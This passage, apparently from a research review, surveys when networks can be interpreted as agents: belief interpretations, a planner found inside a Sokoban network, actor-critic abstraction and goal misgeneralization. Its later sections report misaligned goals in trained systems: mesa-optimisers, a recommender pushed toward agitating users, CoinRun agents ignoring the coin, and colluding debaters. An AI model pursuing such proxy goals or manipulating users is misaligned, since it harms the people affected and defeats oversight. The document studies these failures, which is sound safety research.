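Both interpretations exactly match how the machine's state changes. Both maps are also simple, so this problem differs from the one with untrained networks, where a complicated map supplied the algorithm. The machine's outputs can help us choose between the interpretations. If it gives a 55 per cent chance of heads after ten heads and eight tails, it fits the first interpretation but not the second. But if it only guesses "heads" or "tails", both interpretations imply the same guess every time. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's dynamics alone cannot determine the correct interpretation, though they leave open whether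 its history could, for instance if a designer had intended one of them.

The condition doesn't mention the real environment, so the beliefs can be consistent and wrong. For example, a counting machine treats its inputs as independent flips even if someone chooses them according to a pattern. But the condition does rule out some interpretations. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other after any input, the only interpretations that fit are trivial ones in which its beliefs never change.

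### When actions fit the beliefs

A system with beliefs but no goals or actions isn't yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add the rest using *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP is a decision problem in which actions affect a hidden state, the agent receives only indirect observations of that state, and each combination of state and action has a reward. A machine counts as solving one if it meets two conditions:

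- Its states have an interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule, taking the machine's own actions into account.
- In every state, its output is an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo's worked example, taken from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, shows why both conditions are needed. The hidden state is good or bad. Action 1 gives a reward of 4 in the good state and −4 in the bad one, while action 2 gives 0 and −3. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of the good state, and takes action 1 only when this number is below 0.1188. The formulas for updating the number follow Bayes' rule, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the printed rule for choosing actions can't be optimal. When the stored number is 1, the machine takes action 2, which gives 0 in the good state,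 instead of action 1, which gives 4. Later rewards don't make up for this, because always taking action 1 would average about −0.9 per step, and the printed machine can't do better than −1.5. Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik for the proof of optimality and have probably swapped the two actions.

The reward is also part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes it. Doubling every reward would leave the optimal actions unchanged, so the definition can at best identify a family of goals. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so a trained network whose updates are always slightly off would fail, even if the description were useful. Avoiding this would require adding a measure of approximate agreement.

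As a test of an agent model, the definition is stricter than the 2020 study because it applies to every state of the machine, including those that no episode reaches. It is also more lenient, because it treats each state as a whole and doesn't require separate parts of the machine to hold the belief, the estimated rewards and the choice. A lookup table could qualify as an agent under this definition but fail a test that swaps those parts one by one.

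### Controllers that model their environment

In control theory, the *internal model principle* states that, under certain assumptions, a controller that keeps a system on target despite outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove that such a model always gives rise to an interpretation in terms of beliefs.

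Suppose the environment cycles through twelve states, like the hours on a clock, and the controller cycles through four states in step with it. Each controller state then corresponds to three hours. When the controller is in its first state, it "believes" that the hour is 1, 5 or 9, and one step later that it is 2, 6 or 10. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and they change consistently as time passes.

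The beliefs are also very limited. No two of them overlap, and no observation ever alters them, whereas the bandit player's beliefs depend on what it observes. This follows from the assumption that the controller stops responding to feedback once the system is on target. Baltieri and colleagues note that many real controllers violate it, for example when they have to correct for noise. To show that the controller models the environment in particular, the principle also requires the environment's state to determine the state of everything else, an assumption they find hard to justify. So the result connects two meanings of "model", but a network's success at a task isn't enough to conclude that it has the beliefs a theorem assumes. (Theorems that infer a world model from an agent's choices rest on different assumptions.)

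### Replacing beliefs in transformers

More recent studies have intervened on the beliefs themselves. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by two simple random machines that respond to each other. An ideal observer would keep a separate belief about the hidden state of each machine. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained network, explaining at least 99.2 per cent of their variation.

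Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's belief about one machine with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left its other belief unchanged. If the network uses these beliefs, its new prediction should match the one Bayes' rule gives for the new pair. On a scale where 0 means the swap had no effect and 100 means the new predictions were as accurate as the network's normal ones, the swap scored about 98. Partial swaps produced intermediate predictions. This is much closer to a test of causal abstraction than the 2020 comparison, because it changes one high-level variable at a time and checks the result against an exact prediction. The swap did not work for every process they tried.

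Separate beliefs also need far fewer dimensions than a joint belief. In a version where several machines pass messages around a circle, five separate beliefs need 40 dimensions, while one joint belief needs 59,048. With three or more machines, the networks used very close to the number of dimensions that separate beliefs need. But this saving depends on what the network observes. In another experiment, hiding one machine's outputs meant the ideal observer had to track a joint belief, and the networks' representations grew as well. The separate variables of an agent model may therefore be easier to find in a network that observes every agent's actions than in one that observes only some of them.

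Large language models appear to form such beliefs from the text in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) steers and replaces these beliefs, and identifies a problem that also applies to the coin example. A belief contains the information needed for the next prediction, so changing the belief may work only because it changes the prediction directly. One remedy is to change the belief but keep the next prediction the same, for example by replacing the belief formed after three heads and one tail with the belief formed after a single head. Steering in such directions still had a distinctive effect on the models' representations.

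A direction that resembles a belief may lack some of what a Bayesian would store. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found a candidate belief direction in 45 small transformers. That direction records which way the evidence points but not how many pieces of evidence there are. In the coin task, such a network would treat one head and ten heads alike.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a standard that the 2020 study would not have met. It tests proposed states of a transformer against a known random process. The states must follow the right transitions on new data and have the predicted effect when an experimenter intervenes on them. Such tests can support the part of an agent model that concerns beliefs, but they do not test its choice rule, because the transformers only predict the next symbol and have no levers to choose between.

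## The planner inside a Sokoban-playing network

The bandit-playing networks made almost the same choices as an ideal agent, but that did not show that they reached those choices in the same way. Researchers have asked for years whether any system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote the earliest post on LessWrong's page on this question, *Agent-Structure Problem*, in 2019. A positive answer would make it much easier to show that a theorem applies to a network. Many theorems assume an agent that searches for good plans, and strong performance would then be enough to show that a network does so.

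### Search and lookup tables

The usual counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history. It can behave exactly like an agent without containing goals, beliefs or search. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) describes two responses. Alex Altair ruled such tables out in 2024. Garrabrant had earlier allowed them, but expected to find an optimiser somewhere in the process that produced them. Ruling them out is reasonable for physical machines, because a table covering every history of 100 yes-or-no observations would need more than 10³⁰ rows.

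In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth says an answer to this problem must concern a system's internal structure, so a theorem that the system behaves as if it were searching does not count. He defines a search process as a part of the system that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, with almost no other interaction with the rest of the system. In the comments, Alex Flint describes a planner that would fail this test. It samples many possible models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly for each one, so it ends up with much the same plan as an agent with an explicit world model, but its memory never contains such a model.

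Performance does imply a little structure under some conditions. The post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* treats a policy as a machine with finitely many states and lets its environment grow without limit. A finite table eventually runs out of rows and gives every new situation the same default action. From then on, its successes grow no faster than those of a machine that always takes that action. A policy that does better than every machine that always takes one action must have at least two loops among its states, which let it treat infinitely many inputs alike. According to the post, two loops are still far from an agent. No theorem yet shows that good behaviour implies a planner, so researchers have looked for planners inside particular networks.

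### Pushing boxes without a built-in planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The best-studied Sokoban network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. Its training is *model-free*, meaning that it learns from rewards and has no built-in component for predicting what its moves will do. Its memory has three layers of 32 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

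The DRC behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count it as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers trained linear probes on the network's memory at each square to predict the direction from which the player will next enter the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. These probes far outperformed probes given only the board. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. The plans seemed to extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed after reaching an obstacle.

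Decoding a future move from a network does not show that the network uses that information. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to forage in a simulated world and tried to decode its future positions from its memory. They treat the decoding results, together with the network's direct returns to known food patches, as evidence of planning-like behaviour. But the future positions of a network that follows fixed habits are also predictable.

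Bush and colleagues therefore intervened on the network's memory, using boards they designed with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at every square of the short route, and the direction for the first move along the long route at that route's start. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 boards of each type, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

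| Layer | Player's route | Random direction | Box's route | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The experimenters blocked one route and supplied only the first move of the other, longer one, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the probes also decoded the long route after the intervention. This is good evidence that the decoded routes guide behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the network finds them. The evidence for a search from both ends came from inspecting images of decoded plans.

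### Reading the route from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of another trained DRC and found that probes are unnecessary. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from that square. They call 59 channels *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight hold the next move, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

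Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box must cross the square going right and another must later cross it going down, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from one move to the next, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

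They also edited the channels to try to make the network choose a different move from the one it was about to make. The scores below are the percentage of attempts that worked, from a set of 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, at the player's square | 98.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Player channels | 53.2 |
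| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5 |
| Probe direction for the player | 20.7 |

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 0.8 to a path channel and 0.6 to a second channel that only correlates with the plan. A change of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the path channel by only 0.8, and a larger change disturbs the second channel more. Training a probe to predict well does not discourage it from using the second channel.

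The advantage is large for the player's moves but small for boxes, where the margins of error (about 2 points each) overlap. The channels that score near 100 hold little more than the move the network is about to make, so their scores are not evidence that the channels describe the plan better than the probes do. The player channels score only 53 because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude those moves.

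### How a route grows and how it dies

Because each channel has a meaning, the weights between channels can be read as rules. A *convolution kernel* is a small grid of weights used to compute each square's new value from that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. When a square is marked "push right", one kernel in the DRC adds "push right" to the square to its right, where the box will be after the push. Another adds it to the square to the left, where the box must have come from. Other kernels let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

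In an idealised corridor of six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the box needs a push right from each of squares 1 to 5. The image first activates "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and square 5, next to the target. One round of the kernels adds squares 2 and 4, and the next round joins the two pieces at square 3. Negative signals at the target and at walls stop the route from growing past them.

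The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. On one large board, a route growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall, where the channel became strongly negative. The kernels pass on negative values the same way they pass on positive ones, so the negative value spread back along the route and weakened it until another branch at the junction replaced it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near that wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

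They repeated this test on cases from 512 boards in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 49 per cent for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values there have other functions, such as settling conflicts between directions. That may be right, but they did not separate these cases and measure again.

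When two routes leave the same square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. On a board with two equally good routes, deleting the weights between "down" and "right" left both routes active. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points, and most of these had the same pattern of suppression.

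A lookup table would be useless on boards larger than any in training, but these kernels work on any square. The original network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved zigzag puzzles up to 15 × 15. On larger ones its routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25. (The part that normally selects the move accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a probe.)

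A later result also fits this account, since a network that keeps its plan between moves should need less computation per move. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Sokoban networks with memory performed best with two to four layers, while networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers when they had a large computing budget.

### The planner as a high-level model

The findings can be written as a causal model with five variables:

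- *Board* holds the positions of walls, boxes, targets and the player.
- *Route* gives each square and direction a number, positive for a planned push and negative for a rejected one.
- *Walk* does the same for the player's own steps.
- *Next* is the coming move.
- *Action* is the move the network makes.

Route changes with every round of computation. Leaving out the network's gates, its value after round n for square x and direction d is roughly

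Routeₙ(x, d) = f[Board(x, d) + a × Routeₙ₋₁(neighbours of x) − b × Routeₙ₋₁(x, other directions)].

Here Board(x, d) is positive next to boxes and targets and negative at obstacles, a and b are positive weights, and f bounds the result. The a term extends routes and carries rejections back along them, and the b term makes directions compete.

The published interventions cover some of the arrows in this model much better than others:

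| Arrow | Intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Board → Route | None | Weights that start routes and stop them at obstacles |
| Route → Route, extension | Strengthened the memory weights | Routes reach further on large boards |
| Route → Route, rejection | Made negative values positive | Plan kept in 85% or 49% of cases |
| Route → Route, competition | Deleted weights between two directions | Both routes survive, on one board |
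| Route → Walk | None on this arrow alone | Weights that copy the box's route, shifted by one square |
| Walk → Next | None on this arrow alone | Editing Walk changes the action in 53% of cases |
| Next → Action | Edited the next-move channels | Action changes in 99% or more |

Editing Route changed the action 86 per cent of the time, which supports the chain from Route to Action as a whole but not each link in it. The rejection test is also less direct than it looks, because the number it changes belongs to the route itself. Making that number positive amounts to putting "push right" into the route at a wall. This is why the model has no separate variable for obstacles the network has detected.

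Neither study ran an interchange intervention, so there is no IIA for this model. One could take two boards that differ only in where the targets are, run the network on the first, and set its path channels to their values from the second. The high-level model predicts that the network will then push a box towards the second board's target. It also predicts how many rounds it will take for the original route to return, since Board keeps feeding into Route. A network that merely reacted to the path channels would be unlikely to match both predictions.

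Even a model with a perfect score would leave out part of the network's behaviour. The network sometimes pushes one box a few squares, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how it decides when to switch, and the model has no variable for this decision. They also report that moving the player by one square can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

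All this took a lot of manual work, which AI may be able to reduce. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network but not the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the team rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 findings. It was better at finding representations than at intervening on them, and it did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The language models may have seen Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper in training, but memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19 per cent of the findings.

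### A learned optimiser, but of what?

A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Evan Hubinger and others introduced the term in 2019 because they worried that such a system's goal might differ from the reward used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network proves agentic mesa-optimisers exist, citing its planning process and a learned value function in the path channels.

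There is strong evidence that the network plans. It builds routes several moves ahead, drops those that fail, chooses among the rest and acts on the result. Interventions support each of these steps to some degree. By Wentworth's standard, though, it isn't clearly a search process. It handles targets in any position, but nobody has shown that it can plan for a different kind of goal. It also doesn't have a planner that consults a separate world model. The same kernels encode where a pushed box will go and carry out the search, much as Flint suggested could happen.

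It is more doubtful that the network has a value function. Activations spread from targets and obstacles along a route, and the network selects the direction with the strongest activation, so the activations play a role similar to estimates of how good each push is. But they do not measure reward. Training subtracts 0.1 points for each step, so a longer route should have a lower value, and the activations include no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner.

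To test whether the network prefers the shorter route or the one that connects first, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each lacked two squares, the network chose the longer route, whose straight final stretch gave it a stronger activation, even though the six extra pushes would lower the score by at least 0.6 points. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. No ordinary board would start the network with half-finished routes, so this is weak evidence of how often it wastes moves in normal play. But the experiment distinguishes two high-level models that usually predict the same choice, "take the route with the highest reward" and "take the route that connects first", and the network's behavior is closer to the second.

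The DRC also outputs an estimate of future reward. Its training algorithm uses this estimate, but the network computes it alongside the move and does not use it to choose the move. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the estimate comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network derives the estimate from its plan, whereas the utility maximiser in a theorem uses estimated value to choose its plan. Evidence that the network plans is therefore not enough to justify applying a theorem that requires optimal choice. There is much better support for applying a theorem that requires only that the network's moves depend on a predicted route to the target.

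### Planning a rhyme

The same question applies to language models, but there is less evidence to answer it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to complete rhyming couplets. A model could choose a rhyme, such as "night" for a first line ending in "fright", before it starts the second line. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme.

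They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, which is an interchange intervention. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, but the test used only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well in both, so these models apparently take the rhyme from that word, even though the line break contains the same information.

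Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyming word to the line break. An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also found evidence of planning at the line break. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports replicating that finding in open models. In those models, methods that edit the residual stream worked for recalling facts but failed for planning, so a failed edit of this kind is weak evidence that a model has no plan.

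These swaps move a rhyme from one prompt to another, but they do not show a model proposing several endings, predicting where each would lead and rejecting some, as the Sokoban network does with routes. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* argues that language models are capable mainly because they store a vast number of short computations, and that they lack the structure of an optimiser. On this view, the single token passed from one step to the next carries too little information to support much search. A commenter objects that later steps can also read the model's internal states from earlier positions, and Gemma's use of the line break is an example.

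## An actor and a critic described as one agent

The Sokoban network is a single system trained for a single reward. Other systems have several parts with different objectives, and it isn't obvious which part a theorem about agents should describe. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to decide when several agents can be described as one. Their low-level model is an agent model, and their high-level model describes the same system with fewer agents.

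### An incentive that neither part has

*Actor-critic* methods are a common way to train a two-part system by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, and the critic learns to match its predictions to the rewards that follow.

For example, in one version of the recommender, the actor chooses an apolitical or a political post, the post leaves the user calm or agitated, and the user then clicks or doesn't. Suppose apolitical posts agitate 10 per cent of users and political posts 70 per cent. Calm users click 20 per cent of the time and agitated users 60 per cent. Apolitical posts then get clicks from 24 per cent of users (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) and political posts from 48 per cent.

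Let Q(post) be the critic's prediction for a post, and let R be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The two utilities are

actor: Y = Q(post), critic: W = −(R − Y)².

Under the theorem about control incentives, an agent can have an incentive to control the user's mood only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through the mood to the agent's utility. The actor's utility depends on the post and the critic's prediction, but not on the mood. The critic's utility does depend on the mood, but its predictions don't affect the mood. Neither has the incentive, yet the trained pair will show political posts because those posts agitate people.

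Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering Agents* that Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 as an objection to incentive analysis. They attribute the problem to a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. The correct diagram has two agents, and the theorem covers only diagrams with one. They also drew a coarser diagram in which a single agent chooses the post to maximise reward. The theorem gives the right answer there, but they did not prove that the coarser diagram is a legitimate description of the actor and critic. Jørgensen and colleagues supply that proof.

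### Policies that respond to their surroundings

The proof needs a causal model in which policies can change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives every ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the first depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the user's mood is the pair of percentages 10 and 70, the mechanism for clicks is the pair 20 and 60, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy. In the resulting *mechanised causal model*, there can be arrows between mechanisms, because an agent may choose its policy based on how the rest of the world works.

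An experimenter can now intervene in two ways. One is to calm a single user down after a political post, which changes that user's mood but leaves both policies unchanged. The other is to change the mechanism so that political posts stop agitating anyone, and the actor and critic then learn under the new conditions. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of intervention post-policy and the second pre-policy.

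If political posts agitate nobody, 20 per cent of the users who see them click. The critic lowers its prediction for political posts from 48 to 20, and the actor switches to apolitical posts, which 24 per cent still click. But if the experimenter holds the critic's predictions at 24 for apolitical posts and 48 for political ones, the actor keeps showing political posts. The actor's policy therefore responds to users' moods only through the critic.

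A *rationality relation* specifies which policies an agent could choose for each setting of the other mechanisms. The usual one is best response, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility, but a relation could allow any policy whose expected utility is close to the maximum. Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if its value satisfies the relation for every setting of the other mechanisms.

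Mechanisms also expose a problem with the safer recommender described earlier, which is rewarded for the clicks that a separate user model predicts. If the designers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the model, then the reward, and then the policy. The recommender would then adapt to its own influence on people, even though no path in its diagram runs from the post through the user's opinion to the reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy responds to other mechanisms. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to check how the designers built the reward as well as the diagram.

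A *mechanised abstraction* compares two mechanised models. Its condition resembles the one for exact transformation:

τ(Settle(L_i)) = Settle(H_ω(i)).

An intervention i sets some of the low-level mechanisms, and ω translates it into an intervention on the high-level mechanisms. An outcome is a probability distribution over the ordinary variables, and Settle gives every outcome that can arise once all the policies fit their surroundings and one another. There may be several, and the two sides must have the same ones. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the high-level mechanisms corresponds to some low-level setting.

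### Removing the critic by substitution

For the actor and critic, the high-level model keeps only the post, the mood and the click. It has no counterpart for the critic or for the two utilities Y and W. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that an apolitical and a political post agitate the user, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances that a calm and an agitated user click. The critic's predictions are

q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁, q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁,

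and the actor shows the political post if q₁ is at least as large as q₀. Substituting the two formulas into the actor's rule removes the critic. What remains is a single agent that compares the expected clicks directly. The two models make the same choice for every value of the four chances, as in these examples:

| Change to users | Critic's prediction, apolitical | Critic's prediction, political | Actor's choice | Single agent's choice |
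|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 48% | political | political |
| Political posts agitate nobody | 24% | 20% | apolitical | apolitical |
| Agitated users click 10% of the time | 19% | 13% | apolitical | apolitical |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the high-level model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the pair, and that its one agent always plays a best response with the reward as its utility. This model has a path from the post through the mood to the reward, so the theorem allows the incentive that was missing before. The incentive is also present with the original numbers, because the click rate falls from 48 to 24 per cent if the post stays political but users are given the mood an apolitical post would have produced.

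The proof assumes more than the actor and critic each playing a best response to the other. Suppose the critic predicts 24 per cent for apolitical posts and 0 for political ones. The actor then always shows apolitical posts, so the critic is right about every post users see and is not penalised for its error about political ones. Neither can do better by changing alone, but they get only half the available clicks. The equations exclude this case by requiring the critic to be right about both kinds of post. If the actor occasionally tried each kind, the critic would be penalised for errors about either, which is one use of random exploration in training.

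The abstraction also doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because the critic has no high-level counterpart. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions, the actor would keep following them regardless of what happened to the users, so the pair acts as one reward maximiser only while the critic can keep learning.

A shared utility does not guarantee such an abstraction. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 for each. Two separate agents can also both choose 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The two models therefore allow different outcomes, and the abstraction fails.

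Jørgensen and colleagues show that if each agent chooses assuming the other will adapt to it, only the better outcome remains, and they conclude that the pair counts as one agent. The agents would also have to break ties in the same way. If both matching choices gave a reward of 1, each agent would be indifferent between them, and the two could pick different numbers and get no reward.

### Agents with a constant utility

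If the utility is unrestricted, the definition counts everything as an agent. For example, anything a rock does is a best response if its utility is the same whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They define a *non-trivial agent* as an agent that, given the same immediate information, behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition, but the actor meets it because it switches posts when users change.

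This condition tests whether a system responds, but not whether its utility depends on what the system does. For example, a recommender whose training always selects the post with the fewest clicks responds to changes in users. Every choice it makes is also a best response under a constant utility, so it is a non-trivial agent with that utility. Calling a system a non-trivial agent is therefore informative only alongside a specific utility that depends on what the system does. The actor-critic result meets this standard because it specifies the reward and shows that the choice is optimal for it in every setting.

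A second proposition shows that a high-level variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if the high-level model is a strong abstraction, the low-level mechanisms behind the variable never respond to anything, and the high-level model keeps every low-level state of the variable's direct causes distinct. Given the direct causes, the low-level behaviour is the same in every setting, and translating it into high-level terms cannot make it vary.

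The condition on direct causes is necessary because merging them can make a system appear to respond when it has not. For example, a fixed program might show political posts to news readers and apolitical posts to sports fans. If the high-level model merges both groups into "users" and the share of news readers rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the program will appear to have changed its policy towards users, although it has not.

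Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help with safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and the benefit disappears if they collude. This proposition would not cover debaters that adapt to each other, because it requires mechanisms that never respond to one another.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how closely a group can approximate one agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total each vote on how much to pollute. If q is a country's pollution and T is the total for all five countries, a citizen's utility is

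aq − bq² − dT²,

where a, b and d differ between citizens. A tax or a campaign can lower a citizen's a, the benefit from the country's own pollution. The low-level model includes every citizen. The high-level model has only the five countries, each with a utility of the same form and its own values A, B and D. A country that plays a best response pollutes at the level

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)T.

The researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes, tested it on 500 others, and compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The other two rules use the median vote or let a randomly chosen citizen decide. The table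 gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the countries. The baseline predicts no change in pollution.

| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

For comparison, total pollution is about 8.3 when every citizen has average preferences. Under the first rule, the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so the abstraction is exact and the error of 0.062 comes from the learned translation.

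The countries can have goals despite the result for random dictators. Once someone has drawn the dictators, each country acts exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility. But the translation uses only the citizens' preferences, which don't determine who will be drawn.

The good result for the median vote is weaker evidence than it appears, because the translation can use all 1,000 citizens' preferences to set every country's utility. A perfect translation exists for any rule that always gives a definite result, even one that raises pollution when citizens want less of it. Setting each country's A/B to 2[q + (D/B)T], with the actual pollution levels for q and T, makes the five countries reproduce those levels exactly. With an unrestricted alignment map, one can likewise find any algorithm in a network.

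The low error shows that a network could learn a translation that worked for new changes of the same kind. A stricter test would require each country's utility to depend only on its own citizens. It could also fix one country's pollution and check whether the others respond as the model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and they chose simplicity over realism.

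### Optimal training and optimal computation

Jørgensen and colleagues take what they call a behavioural approach, in which a group is an agent if describing it as an agent predicts what it does. None of these results concerns the inside of a network. The low-level variable for the actor is its whole policy, so the abstraction holds whether the actor estimates the clicks for each post or looks up the answer in a table.

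A trained network is also usually frozen, so if political posts stop agitating people after training, the recommender will keep showing those posts. Kenton and colleagues compare such a network to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the process that trains a network is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

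Saying that a recommender "maximises clicks" can therefore mean that training yields a best response, so that training it on different users would produce the policy that earns the most clicks from them. Researchers can test this by changing the users, retraining the recommender and examining the new policy. It can also mean that the frozen network computes a best response by estimating the clicks for each post and choosing the post with the highest estimate. Researchers can test this by swapping activations while keeping the weights fixed.

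Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they moved it after training, the actor generally ignored it and ran to the end. Networks trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2 per cent of levels were much better at going for it. Training thus adapted to where the coin could be, as a process that maximises reward should, while a network that was already frozen generally kept running to the end of the level.

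The actor's behaviour did not match the critic's values in the altered levels. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Like the Sokoban network's estimate of future reward, the critic's predictions are used only in training, so nothing makes a trained actor follow them. A description of the pair as one reward maximiser could be accurate on the training levels and wrong on these.

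Better training on the same levels may not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can come close to the maximum expected reward in training and still pursue a different goal. For example, if the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the end in one level in a thousand, a policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. The paper also proves that this failure cannot occur if the trained policy minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible score in any level. In its experiments, methods that aim for this were more robust, though they did not always find such a policy.

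A perfectly trained network need not compute expected rewards. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still allows an optimal actor has only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It contains no information about what happens after either choice. An actor with this representation would pass every test of its policy, but it would have no reward estimates to swap.

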